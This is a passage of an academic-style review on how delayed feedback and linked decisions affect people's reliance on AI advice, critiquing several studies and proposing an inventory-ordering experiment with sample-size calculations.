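A simple model shows what a feedback delay could do even to a person who learns perfectly from each result. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. Statisticians write this as a Beta(8,2) distribution. She is right 60% of the time on her own, so she stops relying on the AI when its expected accuracy falls below 60%. Unknown to her, the AI now gets everything wrong. After she has learned of *f* wrong answers, the accuracy she expects is

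$$\frac{8}{10+f}$$

This falls from 80% to 73%, 67%, 62% and 57%. With immediate feedback, she follows four bad answers and then stops. If each outcome arrives *d* decisions late, she still needs four outcomes to change her mind, but she makes *d* more decisions before the fourth arrives. She follows 4 + *d* bad answers in total, or ten when *d* is six.

The number of decisions a person makes during the delay matters more than its length in days. A one-day delay is harmless to someone who consults the AI once a month, but someone who makes 50 decisions a day could follow 54 bad answers before stopping.

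The harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is always wrong, she gives up a 60% chance of being right on her own each time she follows it, so she loses six right answers on average over a delay of ten decisions. If it is right 40% of the time, her chance of being right falls by only 20 percentage points per decision, and she loses an average of two right answers over the same delay.

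A delay can also cause underreliance later. Suppose the developer repairs the AI just when she stops using it, and it is always right from then on. She doesn't know about the repair, but she can still see whether the advice she ignores was right. With immediate feedback, one right answer brings her belief back to 9/15, or 60%, and she returns to the AI. With a delay of six decisions, she learns of six more old failures after she has stopped, and her belief falls to 8/20, or 40%. She then needs ten right answers to return to 60%, and because these also arrive six decisions late, she ignores good advice 16 times instead of once.

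### Beliefs that stay where they are

Real users would probably take longer to stop following the AI. In the earlier experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions, people changed their beliefs about the AI only about half as much as they would under this model. If the user in the example also changes her belief half as much after each wrong answer, she follows eight bad answers with immediate feedback and 8 + *d* with delayed feedback.

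However, this average may describe few people. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the 7,200 belief ratings from that experiment. People did not change their estimate of the AI's accuracy after 67.3% of the answers. When they changed it, they moved it about 95% as far as the model requires. So one user might stop after four bad answers, while another whose estimate never changes would not stop at all.

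The 95% comes only from cases in which people changed their estimate, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly. An unchanged estimate is also ambiguous, because a person whose belief falls from 80% to 78% may not bother to move the slider. People who never moved it in 30 questions were off by 29.5 percentage points on average at the end of each task, compared with 21.1 for everyone else, so they weren't simply right from the start.

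A changed belief need not lead to changed reliance. Biswas and colleagues describe this as a separate kind of failure but leave it to future research. In Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, for example, people with the unhelpful chatbot rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it on the last question. They gave the rating after learning the correct answer to that question, which may have lowered the rating further, so the gap was perhaps smaller when they decided.

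Both experiments gave feedback immediately or not at all. In a study with delayed feedback, a person who kept following a bad AI might not have seen the results yet. She might also have seen them without changing her belief about the AI, or have changed her belief and followed the AI anyway. A study that measured only her reliance could not distinguish between these explanations.

### One result for many pieces of advice

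In the model above, each delayed outcome depends on one answer. When decisions are linked, a single outcome often depends on many pieces of advice, and even a perfect learner can't always tell which of them was bad. Suppose one AI advises a manager on a product's price and another on its launch date. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and the launch succeeds only if both are right.

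The launch fails 36% of the time. After a failure, there is a 56% chance (0.20/0.36) that the pricing advice was wrong, and the same chance that the advice about the date was wrong. The manager should therefore lower her opinion of both AIs. If she blames only one, she will later rely too little on that one and too much on the other.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, report that people blame the wrong decisions. They analyzed results from 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. In each round, players had five aircraft and made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. One AI recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players saw their final score at the end of each round.

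After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one. But the timing of the defense affected scores much more, and players often didn't improve it. Parakh and Feigh conclude that delayed feedback led people to correct the wrong part of their strategy.

The experiment can't show that the delay was responsible, because no group got immediate feedback on each decision. Players could also see the running scores during the game, so their feedback was only partly delayed. They had 30 seconds for each decision, and time pressure alone might have led them to make simple changes. The games also differed in difficulty, so a bad score may have been due to a stronger enemy rather than a bad decision.

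It is also not certain that the players blamed the wrong AI. Parakh and Feigh inferred this from how people played and did not analyze the questionnaires in which players explained what they thought had gone wrong. Both AIs made recommendations for the same five aircraft, so a player who attacked later kept more of them in reserve for defense. Attacking later may instead have been a sensible response to a weak defense.

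## Comparing laboratory results with everyday use

Players in the naval battle game saw their scores within minutes, while a manager may wait a year to find out whether a product launch succeeded. The players' behavior may therefore be a poor guide to hers, even if the experiment was sound. To check whether a finding transfers to a real setting, a researcher can take three steps:

1. Name the target setting, including who decides, what the AI provides and what people can do with it.
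2. List the differences between the experiment and that setting that could change people's behavior.
3. Find an outcome in the target setting that is comparable to the one the experiment measured.

The first step is to name a specific target setting rather than "the real world", because a finding may hold for bakery managers but not for doctors. For example, *Algorithm Aversion* found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. A specific question is whether this also holds for bakery managers who get an AI sales forecast every day and can override it.

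Predicting bread sales instead of students' class ranks probably changes little. A more important difference is that the participants had to choose once for all ten forecasts, while a manager can override today's forecast and accept tomorrow's. People use an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust its forecasts, so this difference should weaken managers' aversion to the AI. The experiment measured a choice, so a survey of managers' trust in the AI would not be comparable. The comparable outcome is how often managers override the AI when they have seen its mistakes and when they haven't.

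### A diagram of decisions and outcomes

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, offer a way to find differences that are easy to overlook. They draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with five main parts:

- *X*, the information the model uses, such as an applicant's test scores
- *Z*, information that only the person has, such as an impression from a conversation
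- *D*, the decision, which combines the person's judgment with the model's prediction
- *Y*\*, the outcome people care about, such as an applicant's success as a student
- *Y*, a recorded stand-in for that outcome, such as a grade average

Arrows run from *X* to both the person's judgment and the model's prediction, but from *Z* only to the person's judgment. In some tasks, which Guerdan and colleagues call decision-dependent, arrows also run from the decision to *Y*\* and *Y*. A medical treatment, for instance, changes the patient's health. Guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar is decision-independent because the guess doesn't change the number.

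The diagram helps with the second step of the transfer check. A researcher asks whether the decision affects the outcome in the target setting, whether people there know things the model doesn't, and how well the recorded outcome matches the one they care about. She then checks whether the experiment had the same features, which it usually didn't. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions with predictive models, and 66 of them assumed that the recorded outcome was the one that mattered, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. None of the 72 experimentally varied the effect of decisions on outcomes. The review excludes experiments on sequential decisions and on text-generating AI, such as chatbots.

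Guerdan and colleagues also apply the diagram to the admissions task in *Algorithm Aversion*. The application data are *X*, and participants had no extra information *Z*. The recorded outcome *Y* combines grades, the respect of fellow students and the prestige of the student's later employer, and is only one possible definition of success. They classify the task as decision-dependent because a university has such records only for students it admitted. They therefore think the findings are most likely to generalize to tasks with the same problem, such as lending and hiring.

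This conclusion is doubtful when applied to reliance. The classification describes how the university's data were produced, but the participants' own forecasts affected nobody. Participants who got feedback also saw the true result for every student, whereas a real admissions officer never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.

Suppose a model recommends admitting 100 of 200 applicants. Twenty of those 100 would do badly, and 40 of the 100 it rejects would have done well, so it is wrong about 60 of the 200 applicants, or 30%. An officer who follows it sees only the 20 mistakes among the students admitted, an error rate of 20%. If seeing mistakes puts people off an algorithm, she may be less averse to it than the participants were. The diagram helps to identify this difference, but measuring how much it matters would require data from real officers.

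### Overriding sales forecasts

Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, analyzed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery company to see what happened when it introduced an AI sales forecasting system. Staff quickly started to rely on the AI's forecasts, and forecast errors fell. Errors were larger overall when people overrode the AI.

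The people at the bakery evidently used an imperfect algorithm for years despite any aversion to it. But this doesn't refute the laboratory finding. Presumably they all saw how the forecasts turned out, and they might have relied on the AI even more if they hadn't.

The larger errors make the overrides look like underreliance. However, Fahse and Schmitt report that both forecasts and sales fell over time. They attribute the lower forecasts to the system's aim of reducing forecast error and, with it, overproduction. They conclude that the smallest forecast error does not always produce the best business result. In the diagram's terms, forecast error depends on *Y*, the recorded sales, while the company cares about its profit.

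A forecast that looks more accurate can lead to lower profit. In an invented example, 100 customers each want a loaf from a bakery that earns $2 on each loaf sold and loses $1 on each one unsold. The AI forecasts demand of 80, so the bakery makes 80 loaves and sells them all. The forecast looks perfect because it matches sales, and the profit is $160. If a manager overrides the AI and makes 110 loaves, her forecast is off by 10, but the profit is $190. If the AI learns from recorded sales, accepting its forecast also adds a day of 80 sales to its data, as if only 80 customers had wanted bread. Each day's decision then affects later forecasts, and scoring each day's error separately would not reveal that effect.

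Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied when people should intervene in AI forecasting. Their field experiment covered demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold through a large Chinese online retailer. In one arrangement, people set up the AI and left the forecasting to it. In another, they intervened at the main steps, and in a third, at every step. The researchers compared the accuracy of the arrangements for products similar in price, turnover and category.

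Human intervention helped most when the forecast was long-term and uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help when the forecast was short-term and uncertainty was high. In the experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti, people became more likely to choose their own forecasts over an algorithm's as outcomes became harder to predict. If managers have the same tendency, they may insist on intervening in some of the cases where it is least likely to help.

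This is only a conjecture, because Revilla and colleagues measured the accuracy of each arrangement, not how far anyone moved toward the AI's forecast. Their result also does not test feedback delay, because people who forecast further ahead not only wait longer for the outcome but also make a different forecast from different information.

### A crowd of forecasters after ChatGPT

Online forecasting platforms record how predictions change over time, including the period when chatbots became widely available. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used these records to look for signs that the errors of language models had spread to forecasters on Metaculus. He took 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, he compared the last crowd forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023.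 He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini the same questions.

The crowd did tend to move toward the models' answers. But models and people may both move toward the truth as evidence comes in, so Spiro separated the two influences:

$$\text{shift} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{outcome} - \text{earlier forecast}) + \beta_2(\text{models' forecast} - \text{earlier forecast})$$

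The coefficient *β*₂ resembles a weight of advice for the whole crowd. Spiro estimated it at 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the crowd's forecast was 40% and the models' forecast was 60%, this effect would have moved the crowd's forecast by about half a percentage point. The estimate is not significantly different from zero, but the analysis had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small.

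Spiro could not tell which forecasters had used AI, so a small effect on the crowd could hide strong reliance by a few. Suppose one forecaster in ten consulted a chatbot and gave its answer a weight of 0.4, which is typical of judge-advisor experiments. The average forecast would have moved 4% of the way toward the chatbot's, which is well within Spiro's interval. Metaculus also reports a median, which a small group may not shift at all.

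The timing makes an effect even harder to find. The later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people would have been using it routinely. GPT-4o did not yet exist, so any forecasters who consulted a chatbot may have got different answers from those Spiro collected. The crowd was also much more accurate than any of the three models, so giving a chatbot little weight may have been appropriate.

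Spiro also reports that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he treats the models as almost a single source. That may overstate their similarity. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so every model's error includes the same unpredictable part of the outcome. Two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 40% and 60% for a series of coin tosses would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99.

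### What people say they did

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines what people do with advice about their own lives, which sales records and forecasting platforms can't show. The study was a randomized trial with 2,302 people, a sample broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. The ninth talked about hobbies or interests.

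Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned for a second session and said whether they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. People were slightly more likely to report following the advice when the researchers had given GPT-4o information about them (77.7% versus 73.6%).

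It is unclear whether participants could answer yes after following only one of the many suggestions a conversation may contain. If people followed each suggestion with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, 59% would follow at least one of four suggestions, and 74% would follow at least one of six. These figures are close to those in the trial, and the conversations about personal problems contained more advice. The gap between the groups might therefore reflect how much advice people received rather than how readily they followed it.

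Self-reports have other weaknesses. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even an accurate report doesn't show that the advice made a difference. A participant who already intended to see a doctor when GPT-4o told her to would truthfully say that she followed the advice. A judge-advisor experiment would have recorded her intention before giving her the advice. The hobby group can't show what participants would have done without the advice, because its members received different advice about different matters.

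The trial also can't show whether people followed too much advice. A second AI model screened GPT-4o's messages, and the software replaced any that it flagged as harmful, so participants had little dangerous advice to reject. People reported following serious advice about as often as trivial advice, which Luettgau and colleagues interpret as a failure to adjust to the stakes. However, following the serious advice was appropriate if the advice was good. The researchers also did not vary the stakes, but had a language model rate them from the transcripts.

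The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the hobby conversations. Right after the session, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the second session. In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, so people motivated to change something may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. No group went without a conversation, so the trial can't show whether talking to GPT-4o was better or worse than not talking to it. A few weeks may also be too short to judge advice about a career.

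### Students with a quiz to finish

Chat records show how people used AI without relying on their memory. In autumn 2023, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (*Do Students Rely on AI?*, 2025) gave students at a US university access to ChatGPT-4 during a 30-minute quiz in their regular study sessions, in place of their usual student tutors. Of the 216 students in the AI group, 34 never used it for a quiz question. An experiment that shows everyone the AI's advice can't measure how many people would not have asked for it.

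The other 182 students produced 315 conversations, each about one quiz question. GPT-4o labeled whether ChatGPT's response was correct, whether it addressed the student's request and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants graded the students' final answers. The published counts give these rates:

| ChatGPT's response | Conversations | Student followed it | Right answers among those who followed | Right answers among those who did not |
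|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 (50%) | 35 (43%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 (50%) | 6 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 (57%) | 9 (35%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students relied on the AI too little rather than too much. Students ignored a correct and relevant response and got the question wrong in 46 conversations, but followed a wrong response and got the question wrong in only 13. However, they received far more correct and relevant responses than wrong ones, and the two mistakes were about equally common as a share of the chances to make them, at 22% (46 of 212) and 23% (13 of 56). Students were only slightly more likely to follow a correct and relevant response than a wrong one, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

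Students who followed wrong responses answered the quiz question correctly more often than those who followed correct ones (57% against 50%). The samples are small, but the labels may also partly explain the difference, because they describe whether ChatGPT answered the student's request correctly, not whether it solved the quiz question. For example, one student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and got the correct one, but then divided by 20, apparently a temperature in Celsius, instead of by 293 kelvin.

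This example also shows how hard it can be to decide whether someone followed advice. Zheng and colleagues put it in a category for students who followed a correct response and failed, but their explanation says the student did not follow the response. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels in more than 85% of cases, but the researchers had only 30 hand-labeled conversations and used some of these as examples for the model.

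The students gave no answer before the conversation, so a student who already knew the solution may count as having followed the AI. This problem remains even if, as Zheng and colleagues reasonably argue, a first answer makes little sense for people who are still learning the material.

### Handing a judgment to AI without noticing

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger set of records. They sorted personal questions without a clear right answer by how much of the judgment the user hands over. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two jobs to take treats it as an "oracle", while someone who asks what to consider when comparing the jobs keeps the decision for herself. The researchers drew the same distinction for interpreting people's behavior, judging whether something is right and writing messages. They defined four oracle roles and four others, and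 a language model assigned each request to one of the eight or to none.

The first analysis covered about 68,000 prompts from two collections of real conversations. People treated the AI as an oracle in more than 90% of requests for help understanding someone or judging conduct, compared with about 45% of requests for help choosing what to do.

A longer record of individual use comes from 52 people who donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle requests, in which people asked AI to judge or decide for them, rose over this period. Before seeing an analysis of their own records, the donors ranked how often they used AI in each of eight roles. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role, while random guessing would produce six or seven correct answers. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent,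 the donor had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for other roles. The donors therefore underestimated how often they made oracle requests. After seeing the analysis, 23 donors said they used AI more than they wanted to, and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

The donors are not typical users. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 met the criteria, which included regular use of AI for personal matters, and 52 of these completed the study. Cheng and colleagues also measured only opportunities for reliance, because the records contain people's requests but usually not what they did next. For example, a person who asks whether to leave her job may find the answer unconvincing and stay.

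Their finding is a reason for caution about the self-reports in the UK trial, but it doesn't show that the 75.6% is too high or too low. It is easier to remember whether you acted on a single recent conversation than to rank years of requests. The donors also understated their use of AI as an oracle, whereas a trial participant who wanted to please the researchers would overstate how much advice she followed.

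### Where the results can be compared

Each method records something that the others leave out:

| Method | Quality of the advice | Natural use of AI | Judgment before the advice | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-advisor experiment with fixed AI answers | Known | No | Known | Usually known, if the question has an answer |
| UK trial of personal advice | Screened for harm, but not scored | Partly, since people chose the topic | Unknown | People's own reports |
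| Chat records | Researchers must judge it afterwards | Yes, if people chose to use the AI | Rarely known | Rarely known |
| Records of overridden sales forecasts | Known once sales are in, apart from lost sales | Yes | Usually unknown | Known |
| Crowd forecasts on Metaculus | Known once questions resolve | Yes, but not who used AI | Known for the crowd only | Known |

In both the laboratory and the field, people don't generally refuse advice from a chatbot. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 83% of participants adopted the chatbot's answer when it first disagreed with them, and 76% of people in the UK trial said they had acted on a chatbot's advice. The difference doesn't show that reliance is lower outside the laboratory, because the experiments measured how often people changed their answers after disagreeing with the chatbot, whereas the trial used people's own reports of following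 advice, including advice they already agreed with.

The studies also agree to some extent that people are poor at telling good advice from bad. The students with ChatGPT followed wrong responses almost as often as correct ones, and participants in the nursing experiment could not reliably recognize misleading predictions. The students' results are weaker evidence because the labels were uncertain. Neither result supports a general rate of overreliance, because that rate depends on how often the AI is wrong. People in real jobs also do not always follow AI closely, since the admissions officers' decisions barely changed with the score they saw.

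The bakery's experience with forecasting fits the laboratory finding that people often give a more accurate algorithm too little weight. But an override rate can't be converted into a weight of advice. Suppose a manager would have ordered 200 loaves, sees an AI forecast of 100 and orders 110. She has moved 90% of the way to the advice, but the company records an override. Another manager, who was going to order 100 anyway, accepts the forecast and appears to rely on it completely. On a random sample of days, the company could ask managers for their own forecasts before showing them the AI's, which would help tell these two cases apart. Comparing final orders on those days with orders on other days would show whether being asked first changes what managers order.

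## Designing an experiment on linked decisions and delays

Asking bakery managers for their own forecasts on random days would show how far they rely on an AI, but not whether leftover stock or late results make them rely on it more. To find that out, a researcher has to vary the leftover stock and the delay in results one at a time, keeping everything else the same.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came close to such an experiment. Its 69 participants ordered fashion products over many periods, and unsold stock carried over to the next period. The score was profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it served every customer and never had stock left over. Participants averaged 0.47 when a standard formula recommended orders, and 0.53 when they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasons. The model averaged 0.48 on its own, so people improved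 on its advice, for instance by noticing deliveries that had never arrived. But stock carried over in every game, and the researchers did not vary how soon participants learned the results, so the study can't show the effect of either.

Baek and colleagues published the code of their game, which could be a starting point for the design proposed below. The numbers in the design are choices or calculations, not findings.

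### Six stalls and two factors

Each participant manages six market stalls that sell umbrellas. She visits them in a fixed rotation and places one order per visit, for a total of 48 orders. At each visit, she sees how many umbrellas the stall has left and how many it sold on past days with similar weather. She can forecast demand from these sales and can press a button to see an AI's forecast. After she orders, the umbrellas arrive immediately, and then the customers come.

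The software randomly assigns her to one of four versions:

| | Results right after each order | Results five orders later |
|---|---|---|
| Stall throws unsold umbrellas away | Repeated decisions, immediate feedback | Repeated decisions, delayed feedback |
| Stall keeps unsold umbrellas | Linked decisions, immediate feedback | Linked decisions, delayed feedback |

With only one stall, delaying feedback would interfere with the linked decisions. Someone who stocked 100 umbrellas and finds 30 left knows that she sold 70. The researcher could delay this result only by hiding the stock, and then the participant couldn't order sensibly. With six stalls, participants in the delayed groups learn what a stall sold when they return to it. They then have the information they need to order for that stall, but they have made five more decisions with the same AI before seeing how its forecast turned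 out.

### What has to stay equal

The AI's forecasts are controlled outputs, which the researcher prepares in advance. Suppose a stall's past sales average 60 and the AI forecasts 150. During the first 24 orders, the software draws demand at random from within 40 umbrellas of

$$0.2 \times \text{average past sales} + 0.8 \times \text{AI's forecast}$$

which is 132 in this case. The best weight on the AI is therefore 0.8 by construction. From the 25th order on, the AI gets worse. The two weights swap, so demand centers on 78 and the best weight on the AI is 0.2. A small extra group in each version keeps the good AI until the end. Without this group, a researcher could mistake boredom for a reaction to the worse forecasts.

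All four versions use the same past sales and AI forecasts, so the AI is equally accurate in each. The forecasts can stay the same even when decisions are linked, because they predict demand, which doesn't depend on earlier orders. An AI that recommended orders would have to give different advice for every level of stock. But the experiment can't show how people treat an AI that plans several steps ahead.

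Participants also need equal information. Everyone eventually sees the full demand for every order, including customers the stall had to turn away, as participants did in the game by Baek and colleagues. Otherwise, people who ordered too little would learn less about demand. The results also include the AI's forecast if the participant didn't request it, so people who stop using the AI can still notice when it improves or gets worse.

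Finally, each group should place the same number of orders and see the same number of results. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, describes an experiment in which people set a stock level and got new results every few seconds. If one group in the umbrella game got results that fast and another got a few late ones, the first would have far more experience as well as less delay. Experience may matter even without an AI, since *Learning-by-Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* suggests that how people get experience and feedback can affect how well they order. All participants should therefore practice without the AI first.

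### How leftover stock changes the best order

Boulu-Reshef and Holt (2025), in *Inventory management with carryover in the laboratory*, derive the best stock for this kind of task. It is the level *q* at which

$$F(q) = \frac{p - c - h}{p - (1-\delta)c}$$

Here *F*(*q*) is the probability that demand is no higher than *q*, *p* is the selling price, *c* is the purchase cost, *h* is the cost of holding one umbrella in stock for one visit, and *δ* is the share of unsold umbrellas that are lost. *δ* is 1 if the stall throws them away and 0 if it keeps them.

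Suppose an umbrella sells for $6 and costs $2 to buy and $1 to hold, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 140. If the stall throws unsold umbrellas away, *F*(*q*) is 3/6 and the best stock is 100. If it keeps them, *F*(*q*) is 3/4 and the best stock is 120, because each leftover umbrella saves $2 on the next order. The best order is the best stock minus the umbrellas the stall still has:

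| | Thrown away, $1 holding cost | Kept, $1 holding cost | Kept, $2 holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best stock | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Best order if 30 were left unsold | 100 | 90 | 70 |

In the last column, a participant who orders 70 has used a demand forecast of 100 perfectly, but comparing her order with the forecast would suggest that she ignored it. The researcher therefore has to compare the stock after ordering with the best stock for that participant's version.

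The first two columns would still be hard to compare. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a classic ordering experiment in which units sell for 12 francs and demand is between 1 and 300. The best order is 225 if a unit costs 3 francs and 75 if it costs 9. On average, people order too little in the first case and too much in the second. Boulu-Reshef and Holt found the same tendency when unsold stock carried over. A group whose best stock is 120 might therefore order too little for reasons unrelated to the AI.

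The researcher can solve this by charging $2 for holding in the versions where the stall keeps its umbrellas, which brings the best stock back to 100. Boulu-Reshef and Holt also adjust costs to hold the best stock constant between some of their conditions. With a stock of *q* and sales of *s*, a visit then earns 6*s* − 3*q* dollars if the stall throws away unsold umbrellas. If the stall keeps them and each counts as worth $2, a visit earns 4*s* − 2*q*. The researcher can make these amounts equal by awarding one point per dollar in the first case and 1.5 in the second. At the end, the supplier pays $2 for each umbrella the stalls have kept, so participants have no reason to run down their stock in the last round.

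The same stock now earns the same number of points in every version, but a large mistake can lose more points when umbrellas carry over. At the stall with past sales of 60 and an AI forecast of 150, a participant who hasn't noticed that the AI has become worse stocks 132 umbrellas instead of 78 and loses 102 points on average in any version. Suppose 72 are left and the best stock at the next visit is 50. If the stall keeps them, she can't return the extra 22 and loses another 18 points on average.

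Smaller mistakes don't carry over in this way. If past sales and AI forecasts always lie between 50 and 150, someone who chooses the best stock never has more than 40 umbrellas left and can always reach the best stock next time. The formula therefore stays valid at every visit, but the link between decisions is fairly weak.

A delivery delay would strengthen it. *Durability, Transit Lags, and Optimality of Inventory Management Decisions* (Bloomfield and Kulp, 2013) found in two ordering experiments without AI that such delays made it harder for people to correct earlier mistakes. But the best order would then also depend on umbrellas in transit, so delivery delays would fit better in a follow-up experiment.

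### Measuring reliance without always asking first

Asking people for an order both before and after the advice doesn't suit linked decisions, as Baek and colleagues also note. Asking for a demand forecast is less of a problem, because demand at a stall doesn't depend on earlier orders. Answering before seeing the advice may change how people use it, so the software asks for a forecast on only 12 of the 48 orders, chosen at random. Comparing these with the other orders shows whether asking for a forecast changes reliance.

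To measure reliance on those other orders, the researcher can randomly vary the AI's forecast. Suppose past sales average 100, and one half of the participants can see a forecast of 90 while the other half can see 110. The software draws demand by the same rule for both groups, so the two forecasts are equally good. If the first group stocks 94 umbrellas on average and the second stocks 106, a difference of 20 in the forecast has changed the stock by 12, so the average weight on the AI is 12/20 = 0.6. If only 75% of participants pressed the button to see the forecast, the average weight among them is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. The researcher can therefore tell whether people don't ask for the advice or don't follow it, although only as an average for the group.

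The researcher also records how many points each order loses compared with the best one. Guo and colleagues prefer lost payoff to the distance from the best level of reliance, because relying too much or too little on the AI reduces the payoff only slightly when neither the person nor the AI has much information. The 18 extra points lost in the example should count against the order that left too many umbrellas rather than the next one, because by then the participant could no longer avoid the loss.

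The last outcome is how soon people rely less on the AI after it gets worse. One measure is the number of orders until the average weight falls below 0.5, halfway between the two best weights. The researcher also needs a yes-or-no result for each person, which can come from order 31, when past sales average 80 and the AI forecasts 140. A participant counts as relying on the AI if she looked at its forecast and stocked more than 110 umbrellas. By then, the groups with immediate feedback have seen six results from the worse AI, and the delayed groups have seen one.

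Even an ideal learner would rely on the AI for longer with delayed feedback. If past sales and the AI's forecast differ by 60 on each of the six orders before the test, the change in the AI shifts the range of possible demand, which is 80 umbrellas wide, by 36. Someone who knew both rules for demand would then have a 45% chance (36/80) of being certain of the change after one result, and a 97% chance after six. More reliance in the delayed groups isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researcher has to compare each group with an ideal learner who has seen the same results.

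### How many participants are needed

Suppose the researcher expects 50% of people with delayed feedback and 40% of those with immediate feedback to rely on the AI at order 31. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

or 770 in all. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

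Showing that delays matter more when decisions are linked takes far more people than comparing two groups. Suppose delayed feedback raises reliance from 40% to 50% if stalls throw unsold umbrellas away, and from 40% to 60% if they keep them. The effects are 10 and 20 points, so the researcher has to detect a 10-point difference between them. That estimate contains the random error of four groups instead of two, so each group has to be twice as large. The experiment would need about 770 people in each of the four groups, or 3,080 in all. With 770 in all, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 29%.

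These figures assume one yes-or-no result per person, independent participants, equal groups and no dropout. They don't include the extra groups that keep the good AI.

Repeated measurements can reduce the numbers, but by less than one might hope, because a person who relies on the AI once is likely to do so again. If *m* results from the same person have an average correlation of *r*, the required sample shrinks to a fraction

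$$\frac{1 + (m-1)r}{m}$$

of its original size. With 24 results per person and a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.33, so about 254 people per version would be enough instead of 770. A researcher who treated the 24 results as independent would recruit only 33 per version. Even with an unlimited number of orders, she would need about 231.

A pilot study can estimate the correlation, and the analysis should group each person's results together, as Baek and colleagues did. But the smaller sample is enough only for measuring reliance averaged over many orders. The AI gets worse only once per participant, so a test of how people respond at order 31 still needs the full 3,080 participants.

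### Delays of weeks instead of minutes

In a single session, five orders take only a few minutes, so participants won't forget much before they see the results. A longer version could have eight weekly sessions, with one visit to each stall per session. The delayed groups would then wait a week for each result.

Dropout would be a serious problem. If a quarter of participants leave, the researcher has to recruit about 4,110 people to end up with 3,080. Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose half of a group would rely on the AI at the test order, but 20% of that half and 40% of the other half leave first. Measured reliance is then 57% instead of 50%. If this happens in only one group, it creates a false effect of seven percentage points. Equal pay for every session may reduce dropout, and the researcher should report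 how many people left each version and when. Some dropout is still likely. In the classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, 20 of the 207 planned games are missing from the data.

Learning can also be mistaken for an effect of delay. The delayed groups have seen one result from the worse AI by order 31, while the other groups have seen one by order 26. The researcher should therefore make order 26 a test order too, with the same gap between past sales and the AI's forecast. Comparing all groups at order 31 gives the total effect of the delay. Comparing the delayed groups at order 31 with the others at order 26 shows whether people learn as much from a late result as from an immediate one. The delayed groups have had five more orders of practice in this second comparison, but the researcher can use the groups that keep the good AI to measure how much practice changes reliance.

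People's own forecasting may also change. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 participants. After 10–15 minutes of AI help, people did worse and gave up more often than a comparison group once the help was removed. In the umbrella game, the 12 questions about participants' own forecasts would show such a decline. Someone whose own forecasts have become less accurate has a good reason to rely more on the AI.

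Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how behavior changes with repeated use. They recommend that some people have the algorithm throughout and some never have it, while others gain or lose access at different times. Suppose that in week eight, people who have always had the AI earn 12 points more per order than people who never had it, and people who have just received it earn 20 points more. Getting used to the AI has then reduced the first group's earnings by 8 points per order. The results of people who have just lost access would show whether getting used to the AI has also weakened their unaided decisions.

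With eight sessions, this plan needs 16 groups, or 64 across the four versions of the game. A compromise with fewer groups is to keep one group without the AI until the last week, then give the AI to some of its members and take it away from some of the other participants.

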